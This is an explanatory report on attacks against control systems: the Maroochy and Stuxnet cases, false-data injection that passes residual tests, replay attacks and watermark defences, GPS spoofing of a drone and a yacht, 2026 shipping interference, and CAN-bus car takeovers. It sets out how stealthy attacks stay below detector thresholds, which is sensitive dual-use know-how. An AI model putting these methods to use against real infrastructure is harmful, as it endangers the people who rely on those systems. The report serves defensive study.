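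### Maroochy and Stuxnet

In early 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland began to malfunction. It had 142 pumping stations, each with a small computer that took orders from a control centre by radio and sent back alarms. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that operators saw pumps not running when they should have been, alarms failing to reach the central computer, and stations losing contact.

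The attacker was Vitek Boden, a former site supervisor for the contractor that had installed the system. He drove around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and a stolen station computer, sending commands under the identity numbers of real pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

The operators mistook the attack for ordinary faults. The new system had produced up to three or four faults a day before the attack, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022). The contractor reinstalled and checked everything, but the problems continued, and at first nobody had a log of the radio traffic. An investigator then traced the false messages to station 14, found nothing wrong with the station, and gave it a new number, so that any later message from "station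 14" had to be false. The intruder switched to another number. Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April and found the equipment. At his trial he argued that malfunctions or staff mistakes could have caused some of the messages. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. According to Queensland Judgments, an appeal in 2002 set aside six of his 30 convictions but left the sentence in place.

Unlike the attack at Maroochy, where the operators could see that something was wrong, Stuxnet hid its damage from the operators. A Belarusian antivirus company found the program in 2010. It targeted the Iranian plant at Natanz, which enriched uranium in centrifuges whose rotors spin at 63,000 revolutions a minute. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, shows that Stuxnet contained two different attacks, which many accounts treat as one.

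The older attack raised the gas pressure. It took over the controllers that ran the plant's protective valves, recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, and fed that recording in a loop to the plant's own control program, so the operators' screens and the alarm software showed a normal plant. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but couldn't leave.

In 2009 the attackers added the other attack, which changed the speed of the rotors. It drove them up to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. This attack suspended the normal control program instead of replaying data. The program then stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory, so any screen that took its figures from there would have shown the last normal values.

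Outsiders don't know how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem in at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to 10% of these centrifuges could fail in a normal year, and Langner warns that the problem may have had another cause. He thinks the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early, because sudden mass destruction would have been easier to trace.

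### The residual test

A control system can check its readings against one another. An electricity grid, for example, has more meters than unknown quantities, so the readings overlap. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard method, which starts from the equation

z = Hx + e.

Here x is the list of unknown quantities (the state), z is the list of meter readings, and e is the noise in the meters. The matrix H is a table of numbers that gives the reading each meter would show for any state if there were no noise. The state estimate x̂ is the state that fits all the readings best:

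x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

The matrix W gives more weight to more precise meters. If two equally precise meters measure the same thing, the formula averages their readings.

In this notation the residual is z − Hx̂, with one entry for each meter. To decide whether it is too large, engineers divide each entry by the usual size of that meter's noise, square the results and add them up. If the noise follows a bell curve, this total follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends on the number of spare readings (meters minus unknowns). The engineers choose how many false alarms they can accept, say 1% of checks, and calculate the threshold from the distribution.

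Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, both read 10, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate is 10 and the residuals are zero. If an attacker adds 3 to one sensor, the readings are 13 and 10, the estimate is 11.5, and the residuals are 1.5 and −1.5. Each residual is three standard deviations in size, so the sum of their squares is 9 + 9 = 18. With one spare reading, ordinary noise produces a sum above 6.6 only 1% of the time, so the alarm goes off. The residuals are the same size, so they can't show which sensor is wrong.

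### False data that passes the test

If the attacker adds 3 to both sensor readings, both become 13, the estimate becomes 13, and the residuals are zero again. The test therefore does not detect that the estimate is wrong by 3.

Liu and colleagues, who first presented their attack in 2009, showed that the same thing works on any system of this form. The attacker picks the error c to put into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

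(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. In the two-sensor example, H is a column of two ones and c is 3, so a is 3 for each sensor. If one sensor's scale showed twice the quantity, the attacker would have to add 6 there. The lie works because it is the change in readings that a real change in the state would cause.

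Power engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings at once, including errors that depend on one another. These methods all assumed that bad readings make the residuals large, but an attacker who knows H can create bad readings that do not.

An attacker seldom needs to falsify every meter, because a change in one part of a grid affects only the meters nearby. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that falsifying 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity.

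They were cautious about how practical the attack is. The attacker has to know the current layout of the grid, which power companies guard closely and which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. Many of the meters are in protected substations. The derivation uses a simplified linear model that becomes inaccurate for large grids, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. The attack does show that a small residual means only that the readings are consistent with each other.

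A moving machine adds a check over time. Most use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the laws of motion and then corrects the prediction with the new readings. Leaving out the commands to the motors, the rule is

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + L( y(k) − Cx̂(k) ).

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, C relates the state to the sensor readings, as H did for the grid, and L sets how strongly a residual corrects the estimate. If all of a drone's position readings jumped by 3 metres within a tenth of a second, they would agree with one another but not with the prediction. The attacker therefore has to increase the error at a plausible rate.

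Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, studied an attacker who controls some of the sensors in such a loop and tries to make the system unstable without setting off the alarm. *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) considers an attacker who chooses false data to bring the system as close as possible to a target state, while limiting how much the data raise the chi-square total. Such attacks require detailed knowledge of the system.

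### Replayed readings and a secret signal

An attacker who plays back old readings doesn't have to know the plant's physics, only that the plant should be in a steady state throughout the attack. Mo and Sinopoli analysed this replay attack in 2009, a year before anyone found Stuxnet. Their summary for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares the attacker to intruders who loop old security video while they work.

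The recorded readings are genuine, so their noise looks right and they agree with each other. When the replay starts, the estimate differs a little from what it was at the time of the recording. In many control systems that difference soon fades. The residuals then match those from the time of the recording, and the alarm goes off no more often than usual. In other systems the difference grows, and the ordinary test detects the replay.

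Mo and Sinopoli defend the loop by adding a small, secret random signal to the commands. The controller sends u(k) = u*(k) + Δu(k), where u* is the best command and Δu is the random part, often called a watermark. The real plant responds to Δu, and the estimator is given Δu and uses it to predict that response. A recording contains the response to an old random signal instead of the current one.

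Suppose each command affects only the next reading, and the secret signal shifts that reading by a random amount whose standard deviation is half that of the usual noise. During a replay, the residual is the recorded noise plus the response to the old signal, minus the expected response to the new one. If the usual noise has a variance of 1, the residual's variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, a single replayed reading would raise the alarm only about 3.6% of the time. A test on the sum of 100 squared residuals, also with 1% false alarms, would catch the replay about 74% of the time.

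A stronger signal would catch the attack sooner, but the signal disturbs the real process all the time, even if no attack ever comes. The plant holds its temperature or speed less accurately, or uses more effort to hold it steady.

*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* finds that the signal exposes attackers who only eavesdrop on the system, but fails against those who also use what they intercept to work out a model of the plant. If such an attacker can see the commands, including the secret part, they can use the model to calculate the readings those commands should produce and send these instead of a recording.

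*Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024) makes the added signal from an earlier estimate of the system's state, with a random delay, and applies the method to a temperature control process. Any such signal has to come from equipment the attacker doesn't control. Stuxnet's code ran inside the controllers, where it could have read a secret signal or switched off the check.

### How many sensors an attacker can control

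The defenders described so far only try to detect an attack. Fawzi and colleagues asked when a defender can also recover the system's true state. In their model, an attacker controls up to q of the p sensors and can make them report anything. The defender doesn't know which sensors are compromised, but the set stays the same throughout. The defender knows the system's physics exactly, and there is no noise.

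Recovery is possible only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. In symbols, for every difference d between two states,

| supp(Cd) ∪ supp(CAd) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)d) | > 2q,

where T is the number of time steps and supp picks out the sensors on which the difference shows up.

To see why, take q = 2 and suppose that two states, "left" and "right", differ on only four sensors. If the machine is on the left, the attacker can falsify two of the four to read "right". If it is on the right, the attacker can falsify the other two to read "left". Both cases produce the same readings, so no method can tell the two states apart. The three-drone argument about Byzantine members had the same form.

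Equivalently, the state must stay observable after any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings still determine it. At least one sensor must remain, so q must be less than half of p. This limit is looser than the limit of a third for robots that exchange unsigned messages, because one trusted computer receives all the readings.

Having fewer than half of the sensors under attack is necessary but often not enough. Suppose a car has two position sensors and one speed sensor. Only one of the three is false, and the two position readings differ by a constant 3 metres. The speed reading is consistent with both position readings, so the car can detect that something is wrong but can't determine its own position. Removing both position sensors would leave only the speed, which doesn't determine the position.

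In *Linear system security*, Tang, Kuijper and colleagues (2018) define a system's security index as the smallest number of sensors on which any genuine, non-zero behaviour of the system shows up. If an attacker adds such a behaviour to the readings, the result is something the system could really have done, so no test can detect the attack. The car's index is 2, because a constant shift in position appears on two sensors.

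Their published example has seven sensors and an index of 5. An attacker must compromise at least five sensors to make an attack undetectable, and at least three (half the index, rounded up) to make it uncorrectable.

| Sensors attacked, out of seven | Can the defender detect it? | Can the defender recover the true readings? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Always | Always |
| 3 or 4 | Always | Not guaranteed |
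| 5 or more | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

If the index were 7, the highest possible for seven sensors, the defender could always correct false readings from three sensors and detect them from six. Tang and colleagues recover the readings in that case with a kind of majority vote. The defender works out the system's full behaviour from each sensor's history alone, then takes the version that occurs most often.

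Designers can sometimes raise the limit without adding sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that changing the feedback changes how the machine moves, which can allow the state to be observed through more of the existing sensors while leaving the designer some freedom over performance. They also prove that if any controller can keep a system stable despite false sensors, the state can also be estimated despite them. A designer can therefore concentrate on the estimator and combine it with an ordinary controller.

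### Noise, imperfect models and computing time

Without noise, any nonzero residual proves that something is wrong, but real measurements are noisy, so their residuals are never zero. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of three noisy sensors measuring the same quantity, one of them giving false readings. A simple majority vote fails because the two uncorrupted sensors no longer agree exactly.

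Their method tests the sensors in pairs. For each pair, it runs a Kalman filter that assumes both sensors are reporting correctly, then checks over a long period whether the residuals are as small as ordinary noise should make them. It takes its estimate from the first pair that passes. One sensor in that pair may still be sending false data, but its errors must then be small enough, on average, to do little harm.

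In general, if an attacker controls k of the p sensors, the method achieves with high probability an average squared error close to that of a Kalman filter using p − k honest sensors. If some sensors are better than others, the comparison is with the least informative set of p − k sensors. No estimator can guarantee a lower error than this filter, even if it is told which sensors are false, because the attacker can make those sensors report zero and so provide no information. The guarantee covers only the average error over a long period, so it does not rule out a brief error large enough to send a car off the road.

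The method also needs a separate filter for every possible set of honest sensors. It needs 3 filters for three sensors with one false, 21 for seven with two false, 167,960 for 20 with nine false, and about 145 million for 30 with 14 false. The exact search behind Fawzi's problem is NP-hard, as Tang and colleagues note, and so is finding the robustness of a robot network. Fawzi and colleagues replace the exact search with an easier calculation, borrowed from methods for correcting errors in transmitted data.

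All of this assumes the defender's model of the physics is right. Bulusu observes that real noise seldom follows a bell curve and that machines change with wear and weather. Both make the residuals larger even without an attack. The designer must then raise the threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and false data that keeps the residuals below the new threshold goes undetected.

### How far an attacker can push before an alarm

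Some false data always gets past a detector, so it is useful to ask how much harm that data can do. Suppose a hovering drone has a single position sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre. The alarm goes off if a residual exceeds 3 metres, which ordinary noise causes about once in 370 readings. The estimator corrects its position estimate by a tenth of each residual.

An attacker who knows the estimator and controls the readings can keep every residual just under 3 metres, so no alarm goes off. The estimated position then drifts by almost 0.3 metres per reading, and the controller flies the drone the other way to cancel the false drift. After 100 readings, the drone is about 30 metres from where it should be.

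This detector looks at each reading separately. A detector with memory can add up small discrepancies that all count for little on their own. One common type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total

S(k) = max( 0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b )

and raises the alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Here r is the residual and b is an allowance for ordinary noise. With b = 1 metre and τ = 5 metres, ordinary noise sets off this alarm less often than it does the 3-metre rule. But to avoid it for 100 readings, the attacker has to keep the sum of the residuals below 100 × 1 + 5 = 105 metres, where the other rule allowed almost 300. The drone moves at most 10.5 metres. The attack is slower but still works, because an attacker with enough time can push the drone as far as they like. A second, independent position sensor would limit the distance itself.

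*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) uses this reasoning to compare detectors. It plots the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same number of false alarms. Most comparisons instead measure the share of attacks a detector catches, but an attacker who knows the detector can adjust the false data to avoid detection. Any detector can also score well on that measure if its threshold is set so low that it constantly raises false alarms.

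One review of earlier detection schemes found that many did not limit the impact of stealthy attacks. In tests on real industrial equipment, the right combination and settings reduced the impact in several cases, though not in all. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) measures how much a detector gains from using past readings when the attacker must never raise an alarm. It uses a simulated chemical reactor to compare the single-reading chi-square test with CUSUM and with a chi-square test over several recent readings.

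Drones and cars are harder to protect this way than a reactor that runs under steady conditions. In his review of late 2025, Bulusu writes that a drone's response to commands changes with its load and battery, and a car's with the grip of the road. He considers precise, intermittent attacks hard to distinguish from such disturbances by statistics alone. In crash analyses he cites, a change of payload made a drone unstable when its software kept the old control settings. A residual test could raise an alarm on that drone without an attack, but loosening the test to allow for changing loads also lets an attacker cause deviations of the same size undetected.

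## From 2008: false and jammed satellite navigation signals

A satellite navigation receiver is easier to interfere with than a substation meter, because the attacker does not have to reach the device or its wiring. The receiver takes its readings from faint radio signals, and anyone nearby with a transmitter can send it other signals. Jamming drowns out the genuine signals with noise, while spoofing supplies false ones that the receiver accepts as genuine.

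### How a receiver calculates its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, which changes every distance by the same amount. The measured distance to satellite i is therefore

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. A position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns and the receiver needs four satellites.

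Light travels about 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so a signal that arrives 100 billionths of a second late makes its satellite seem 30 metres further away than it is. If every signal is late by the same amount, only the receiver's clock goes wrong. A spoofer gives each false signal the delay it would have at some other place, so the receiver calculates that it is there. A fifth satellite would give the receiver a spare reading, allowing a residual test of whether the signals agree. But one transmitter can imitate all the satellites in view with signals that agree with one another, and so can pass the test.

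The genuine signals travel more than 20,000 km and are very weak when they arrive, so a low-power transmitter nearby can overpower them. Armed forces encrypt their signals, but the format of civilian signals is public so that any company can build a receiver. Until recently, civilian signals also carried no proof of their origin. In GPS, the American system, the data in the main civilian signal repeat every 12.5 minutes and are almost perfectly predictable for about two hours.

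### Capturing a receiver

Warner and Johnston (2003) pointed out in *GPS Spoofing Countermeasures* that receivers usually notice jamming because they lose the signal, but they had no such warning of spoofing. The simplest way to spoof is with a signal simulator, a device that manufacturers use to test receivers. Its signals don't line up with the real ones, so at first it acts as a jammer. The receiver loses the real satellites, searches again and may lock on to the false signals because they are stronger. The receiver's time or position then jumps, which a well-designed receiver could flag. An attacker can jam for longer beforehand, so that the receiver becomes less certain of its time and position and accepts a bigger jump, but prolonged jamming is itself a warning.

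In *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*, Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues (2008) built a spoofer that misleads a receiver without a sudden jump in the position it calculates. The spoofer receives the same satellites as its target and uses them to produce false signals that match the real ones at the target's antenna. The false signals start out faint and grow stronger until the receiver follows them. The spoofer then shifts their timing gradually, so the calculated position drifts from the true one without any loss of signal.

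A team from Cornell, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas built a spoofer with hardware that cost about $1,500. They started from a Cornell receiver that had taken hundreds of hours to program, and three experienced developers each spent about a week adding the spoofing software. To comply with American radio rules, the team transmitted nothing. They mixed false signals with a recording of real ones and fed the result to a second receiver, which the false signals captured in an attack lasting about 30 seconds. Four makers of high-quality receivers had told the team that they knew about spoofing but had built in no protection.

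### The drone test and the RQ-170

On 19 June 2012 the Texas group tried an improved version on a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the drone hovered automatically about 18 metres above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals made the drone's estimator calculate that the drone was rising, so the controller sent it down. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control.

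The drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. But its estimator used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, so a false speed was enough to force the drone down.

Shepard and colleagues claim only short-term control. Once the spoofer has captured the receiver, the drone's autopilot can't hold a position, so the attacker must steer the drone and always know its true position to within metres. This makes it hard to fly the drone to a chosen place, though crashing it is fairly easy.

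In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's control link, which made it head home on autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civilian ones, but this would have worked only if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* treats the Iranian account as unproven. The 2012 spoofing test can't settle the question, since its target used civilian signals from the start.

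### A slow drift and a yacht

A machine can check its satellite position against an independent source. If a false position drifts away from the true one at 0.1 metres per second, and an alarm goes off when the satellite and independent positions differ by 9 metres, then, ignoring noise, the alarm comes after 9 / 0.1 = 90 seconds.

The alarm may never sound if the backup position depends on the satellite position. Ships get a backup position by dead reckoning, which applies the ship's measured speed and heading to a known starting point. The errors add up, so the crew or the software resets the backup to the satellite position from time to time. If the false satellite position drifts at 0.1 metres per second and the backup is reset every 60 seconds, the difference between them grows to 6 metres, drops to zero and starts again. After an hour the false position is 360 metres out and no alarm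 has sounded. More sophisticated software might treat the drift as an ocean current and correct the backup for it, and the difference would then almost disappear.

The Texas group used this weakness in June 2013 on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, reports that the false position slid sideways at 0.5 metres per second, as if a current were pushing the ship. The captain steered to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned line, and these corrections took the real ship off it. At that speed, a ship moves 200 metres off its line in about seven minutes.

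Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a detector they had designed for such drifts. It missed the slow stage completely. When the team raised the drift to 2 metres per second, the detector gave a timely alarm in four of five runs, which differed only in the timing of the checks. The captain had agreed to the experiment, so it didn't test whether an unsuspecting crew would notice. The ship's speed sensor was also broken, so the analysis had to assume a constant speed.

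Even with good data, if checks are too close together, each new discrepancy is too small to stand out from the effects of wind and current, but if they are too far apart, the ship may be in danger before the next one. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated a best interval of about 100 minutes for a ship that must stay within 3 km of its line and can accept one false alarm a month. At that interval, an attacker who picked the most damaging speed still had about a 67% chance of pushing the ship out of bounds undetected. The chance was about 90% for the yacht's 200-metre corridor and close to zero for a margin of 7 km. They doubt that any other detector using a modern ship's standard navigation sensors would reliably catch a subtle attack in time. Comparing radar with the coastline would help near land, but the two often match poorly even when there is no attack.

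Shipping's existing safeguards against GPS failure came from an accident. In 1995 the antenna cable on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose, and the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The ship was 31 km off course when it ran aground near Nantucket. Afterwards, bridge systems gave clearer warnings of a lost signal, and a second GPS unit became standard. These safeguards don't detect spoofing, because a spoofer causes no loss of signal and gives both units the same false position.

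### Interference with ships in 2025 and 2026

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that the ship's displayed position had jumped hundreds of miles south, disorienting the crew, and that the salvage took more than five weeks. It attributes the grounding to spoofing, while Kassas's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* attributes it to jamming. Neither describes an official investigation. If the position did jump that far, the error was obvious, unlike the gradual drift on the yacht, but recognizing it didn't give the crew their true position.

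Interference became far more widespread on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* reports that within a day ships in the region appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Armed forces were trying to disrupt the navigation of drones and missiles, but their signals reached every receiver in the area.

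Most counts of this interference rely on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions. The positions come from satellite navigation, so interference makes ships appear to jump across the map or circle on dry land. Organisations count the interference in very different units.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
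| Lloyd's List Intelligence, reported by Hunt | 28 February to 3 March 2026 | Interference events, typically lasting three to four hours | 1,735 events on 655 ships |
| Windward, a maritime intelligence company | First quarter of 2026 | "Events", without a definition | About 978,000, of which 98% were in and around the Persian Gulf |
| Windward | Third quarter of 2026 | "Incidents", without a definition | 5,131 a day, on 124,235 ships |
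| UKMTO, a British office that takes reports from merchant ships | 2026, up to late August | Reports that ships chose to send in | 618 |
| UKMTO | One week in late August 2026 | Anomalous AIS positions | 26,358 |

The first-quarter figure comes from Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* (2026), which counts more than 1,100 affected ships in the Gulf. That makes hundreds of events per ship, compared with fewer than three in the Lloyd's List count. One of Windward's events must therefore be much smaller than a spell of several hours, and may be a single false position report. The third-quarter figures, reported by PortNews (2026), average about four incidents per ship. They include more than ten times the 11,600 ships that Windward counted a year earlier. Windward has probably changed its method, so these figures can't show whether interference rose or fell over the year.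 The third-quarter daily average was 0.9% higher than the second quarter's.

UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) shows that even one office's count of interference depends heavily on the method used. Many ships that lose their position never report it, and one affected ship can produce many anomalous positions. Reports in August were below their March peak, and UKMTO considered physical attacks a greater concern than electronic ones. It had recorded 23 projectile strikes on ships since 6 July.

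### Machines without a crew

These counts describe ordinary shipping, where people on the bridge can take over. On 1 October 2026 the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised mariners to practise finding their position by radar, landmarks, the stars and dead reckoning. Many are out of practice, and sailors say in the Down To Earth account that their ships often carry no paper charts. An autonomous machine can use only the alternatives its designers built in. No comparable count exists of drones or crewless ships that interference has sent off course.

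In *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated autonomous aircraft against patterns that spoofers around the world now broadcast, most often false positions that move in circles. They varied which quantities the aircraft took from the false signal. In the circle and polygon tests, every crash happened when the aircraft calculated its heading from false positions. With an independent source of heading, it could still go the wrong way, but it stayed in the air. In one set of circle tests, the aircraft always crashed, between 56 and 207 seconds after the spoofing began, depending on where the false track appeared.

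The simulated aircraft was an F-16 fighter, so the team had to speed up the false tracks. Its sensors had no errors and were not checked against one another. The results suggest that the dependence on heading is worth removing, but they can't be used to estimate a crash rate for real drones.

Some spoofers need to mislead the navigation only briefly. Many consumer drones are programmed not to fly near airports. Romano and colleagues think that signals which place every receiver at an airport are probably meant to trigger this safety rule and make such drones land.

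### Defences and what defeats them

An antenna made of several elements can combine their signals so that noise from one direction cancels out. In general, n elements can cancel at most n − 1 sources, so an attacker can respond with more jammers. Several antennas can also expose a spoofer. A signal that arrives at an angle θ to the line between two antennas a distance d apart reaches one of them earlier by d cos θ / c, where c is the speed of light. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so their signals give different delays, while false signals from one transmitter all give the same delay. Humphreys and colleagues considered this the only fully effective check that a user could install against a spoofer with a single antenna. A coordinated set of spoofers, one beside each of the target's antennas, would defeat it. The extra antennas add size and cost that hardly matter on a ship but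 are a burden on a small drone.

Authentication lets the receiver test whether the data came from a real satellite. Europe's Galileo system has offered this to civilian users since 2025 under the name OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). The satellite sends its data with a short code calculated from the data and a secret key. It releases the key later, and the receiver uses it to check the code. A forger would need the key before its release. The receiver must already have the approximate time, or an attacker could forge messages with keys that have already been released.

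OSNMA protects the data in the signal but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay can therefore pass the check, much as a replay of old sensor readings can pass a residual test. In 2008, Humphreys and colleagues discussed a stronger method that hides the proof of authenticity in the ranging signal. It required changes to the civilian GPS signals, which they thought extremely unlikely in the short term. No form of authentication helps against jamming, and authentication protects only ships and machines with receivers that can use it. Replacing equipment takes time and money.

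Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it by radio. It calculates position by adding up measurements of acceleration and rotation, but small errors add up too. A constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared in one accelerometer puts the position out by ½ × 0.001 × t² metres after t seconds, which is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. This error alone would set off the 9-metre alarm in just over two minutes. Designers must either widen the threshold over time or correct the unit from satellite positions, and a patient spoofer can exploit either choice. Humphreys and colleagues estimated that a receiver with a low-drift inertial unit and a stable clock could hold out for several hours.

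A drone can correct the drift by comparing camera images with a stored map. The Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* traces this method to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which began matching camera images to stored scenes in 1986. Cloud and changes in light or season can make the match fail, and an attacker may be able to mislead the camera. Radar or laser measurements of the ground work through cloud but do badly over flat terrain. Matching the Earth's magnetic field requires a detailed map, and no global one is publicly available.

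The Belfer Center's paper therefore recommends a cascade, in which the drone switches to the next method whenever one fails. In a browser demonstration, a simulated drone passes 44 checkpoints under full cloud. The camera finds a position at none of them, ground matching finds one at 31, and magnetic matching finds one at 10. The drone relies on inertial navigation at the other three. The demonstration includes no sensor noise or attacker, and its route crosses a low coral atoll, where ground matching ought to struggle, so the 93% success rate (41 of 44 checkpoints) is only an illustration of the idea and doesn't forecast real performance.

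Receivers can also use radio signals not meant for navigation. Kassas, whose laboratory develops the technique, reports errors of less than a metre on drones that used signals from mobile phone masts, and of a few metres with signals from Starlink communication satellites. His group has tested it under live GPS jamming at an American air base and on a ship off Greenland. Starlink's signals are stronger than GPS signals and spread over far more frequencies, which makes them harder to jam over a wide area. Phone masts don't cover the open sea, and in a war an enemy can jam or destroy them. Several countries are also building or modernising LORAN, a long-range radio navigation system from the Second World War.

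### Jamming as a reason for autonomy

Much of today's interference is a defence against drones. According to Windward, Russia jams GPS at all its oil export ports to deter Ukrainian attacks. Russian forces have also jammed and spoofed GPS across Ukraine since 2022. Jammers also target the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Without GPS, a pilot can still steer by the drone's camera unless the video link also fails.

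Drone makers responded in two ways. By 2025 both armies were flying drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries video one way and commands the other, so there is no radio link to jam, and a person remains in control until the end of the flight. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. The other response is onboard software that recognises targets. In the simplest version, the pilot chooses a target while the radio link still works, and the drone keeps tracking and approaching it after the link is lost. More autonomous versions would also find and choose the target.

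*Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (Gaur, 2026) reports an interview in which Federico Mantellassi of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research calls jamming one of the key justifications for putting AI into weapons. The military argument is that an enemy can't stop a drone by jamming a link it doesn't need. But without a link, the operator can't call off an attack when a civilian comes into view or the order changes. Mantellassi adds that international rules on radio interference largely exclude military use, which leaves the laws of war as the main constraint.

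According to the Belfer Center's paper, a drone depends more on its navigation as it becomes more autonomous, because no pilot is there to recognise a landmark and correct an error. If the drone navigates and selects targets by camera, an attacker who can no longer jam its radio has a reason to alter what is in the camera's view.

How much control people lose depends on which decisions the software takes over. A drone that follows a target its pilot has already chosen acts alone for the last part of the flight. One that searches a jammed area for its own targets may act alone for hours. Armies have a reason to want that kind too, because a pilot can't choose a target when jamming cuts the video link.

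## From 2010: remote takeover of vehicles and robots

A spoofer can influence a machine only through its sensors, but an attacker who gets into the machine's computers can send commands straight to the brakes or motors. Carmakers long designed their vehicles without accounting for such intrusions.

### Why a car trusted every message

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, each controlling a part such as the engine, the brakes or the door locks. Most of them exchange messages over shared wires called the Controller Area Network, or CAN, which the German supplier Bosch introduced in 1986. A classic CAN message has an identifier for the type of data and up to eight bytes of data. Every computer on the network receives every message and uses the identifiers to select the ones it needs. Nothing in the message proves who sent it, so the brake computer will act on a correctly formed command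 whether it comes from the engine computer, the radio or an attacker's laptop.

CAN checks messages for damage using a 15-bit checksum, which the sender calculates from the rest of the message and the receiver recalculates. If electrical interference scrambles a message completely, the chance that the checksum still matches is about 1 in 32,768 (2¹⁵). A forged message can pass the check every time, because the forger can calculate the correct checksum for it.

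The rule for taking turns has a similar weakness. If two computers start to send at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first, so that urgent data doesn't have to wait. An attacker who sends a constant stream of top-priority messages can therefore stop every other computer from sending.

This design was reasonable as long as the carmaker chose every device on the wires and nobody else could reach those devices. Then carmakers added phone connections, Bluetooth and internet services. They also linked the networks inside the car, because the door locks, for example, need a signal when the airbags go off.

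It is hard to add a way of proving who sent a message on a car's CAN bus, because a standard message carries at most eight bytes of data, which leaves little room for a signature. A later industry scheme, Secure Onboard Communication, adds a shortened authentication code and a counter that lets receivers detect replayed messages. A random guess at a 24-bit code has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. But an attacker who takes over a computer that holds the key can still send valid commands.

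### From a cable to a phone call

For *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues bought two cars of the same 2009 model and plugged a laptop into the diagnostic port under the dashboard. They released the brakes while a car was moving at about 40 miles per hour on a disused runway, so the driver couldn't stop it with the pedal. They could also apply the brakes suddenly and stop the engine.

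Some of the car's computers required an access code before accepting new software. The code had only 16 bits, and a computer allowed one attempt every ten seconds, so trying all 65,536 codes would take about seven and a half days. The carmaker's standard also required computers to reject certain dangerous commands while the car was moving, but some computers accepted them.

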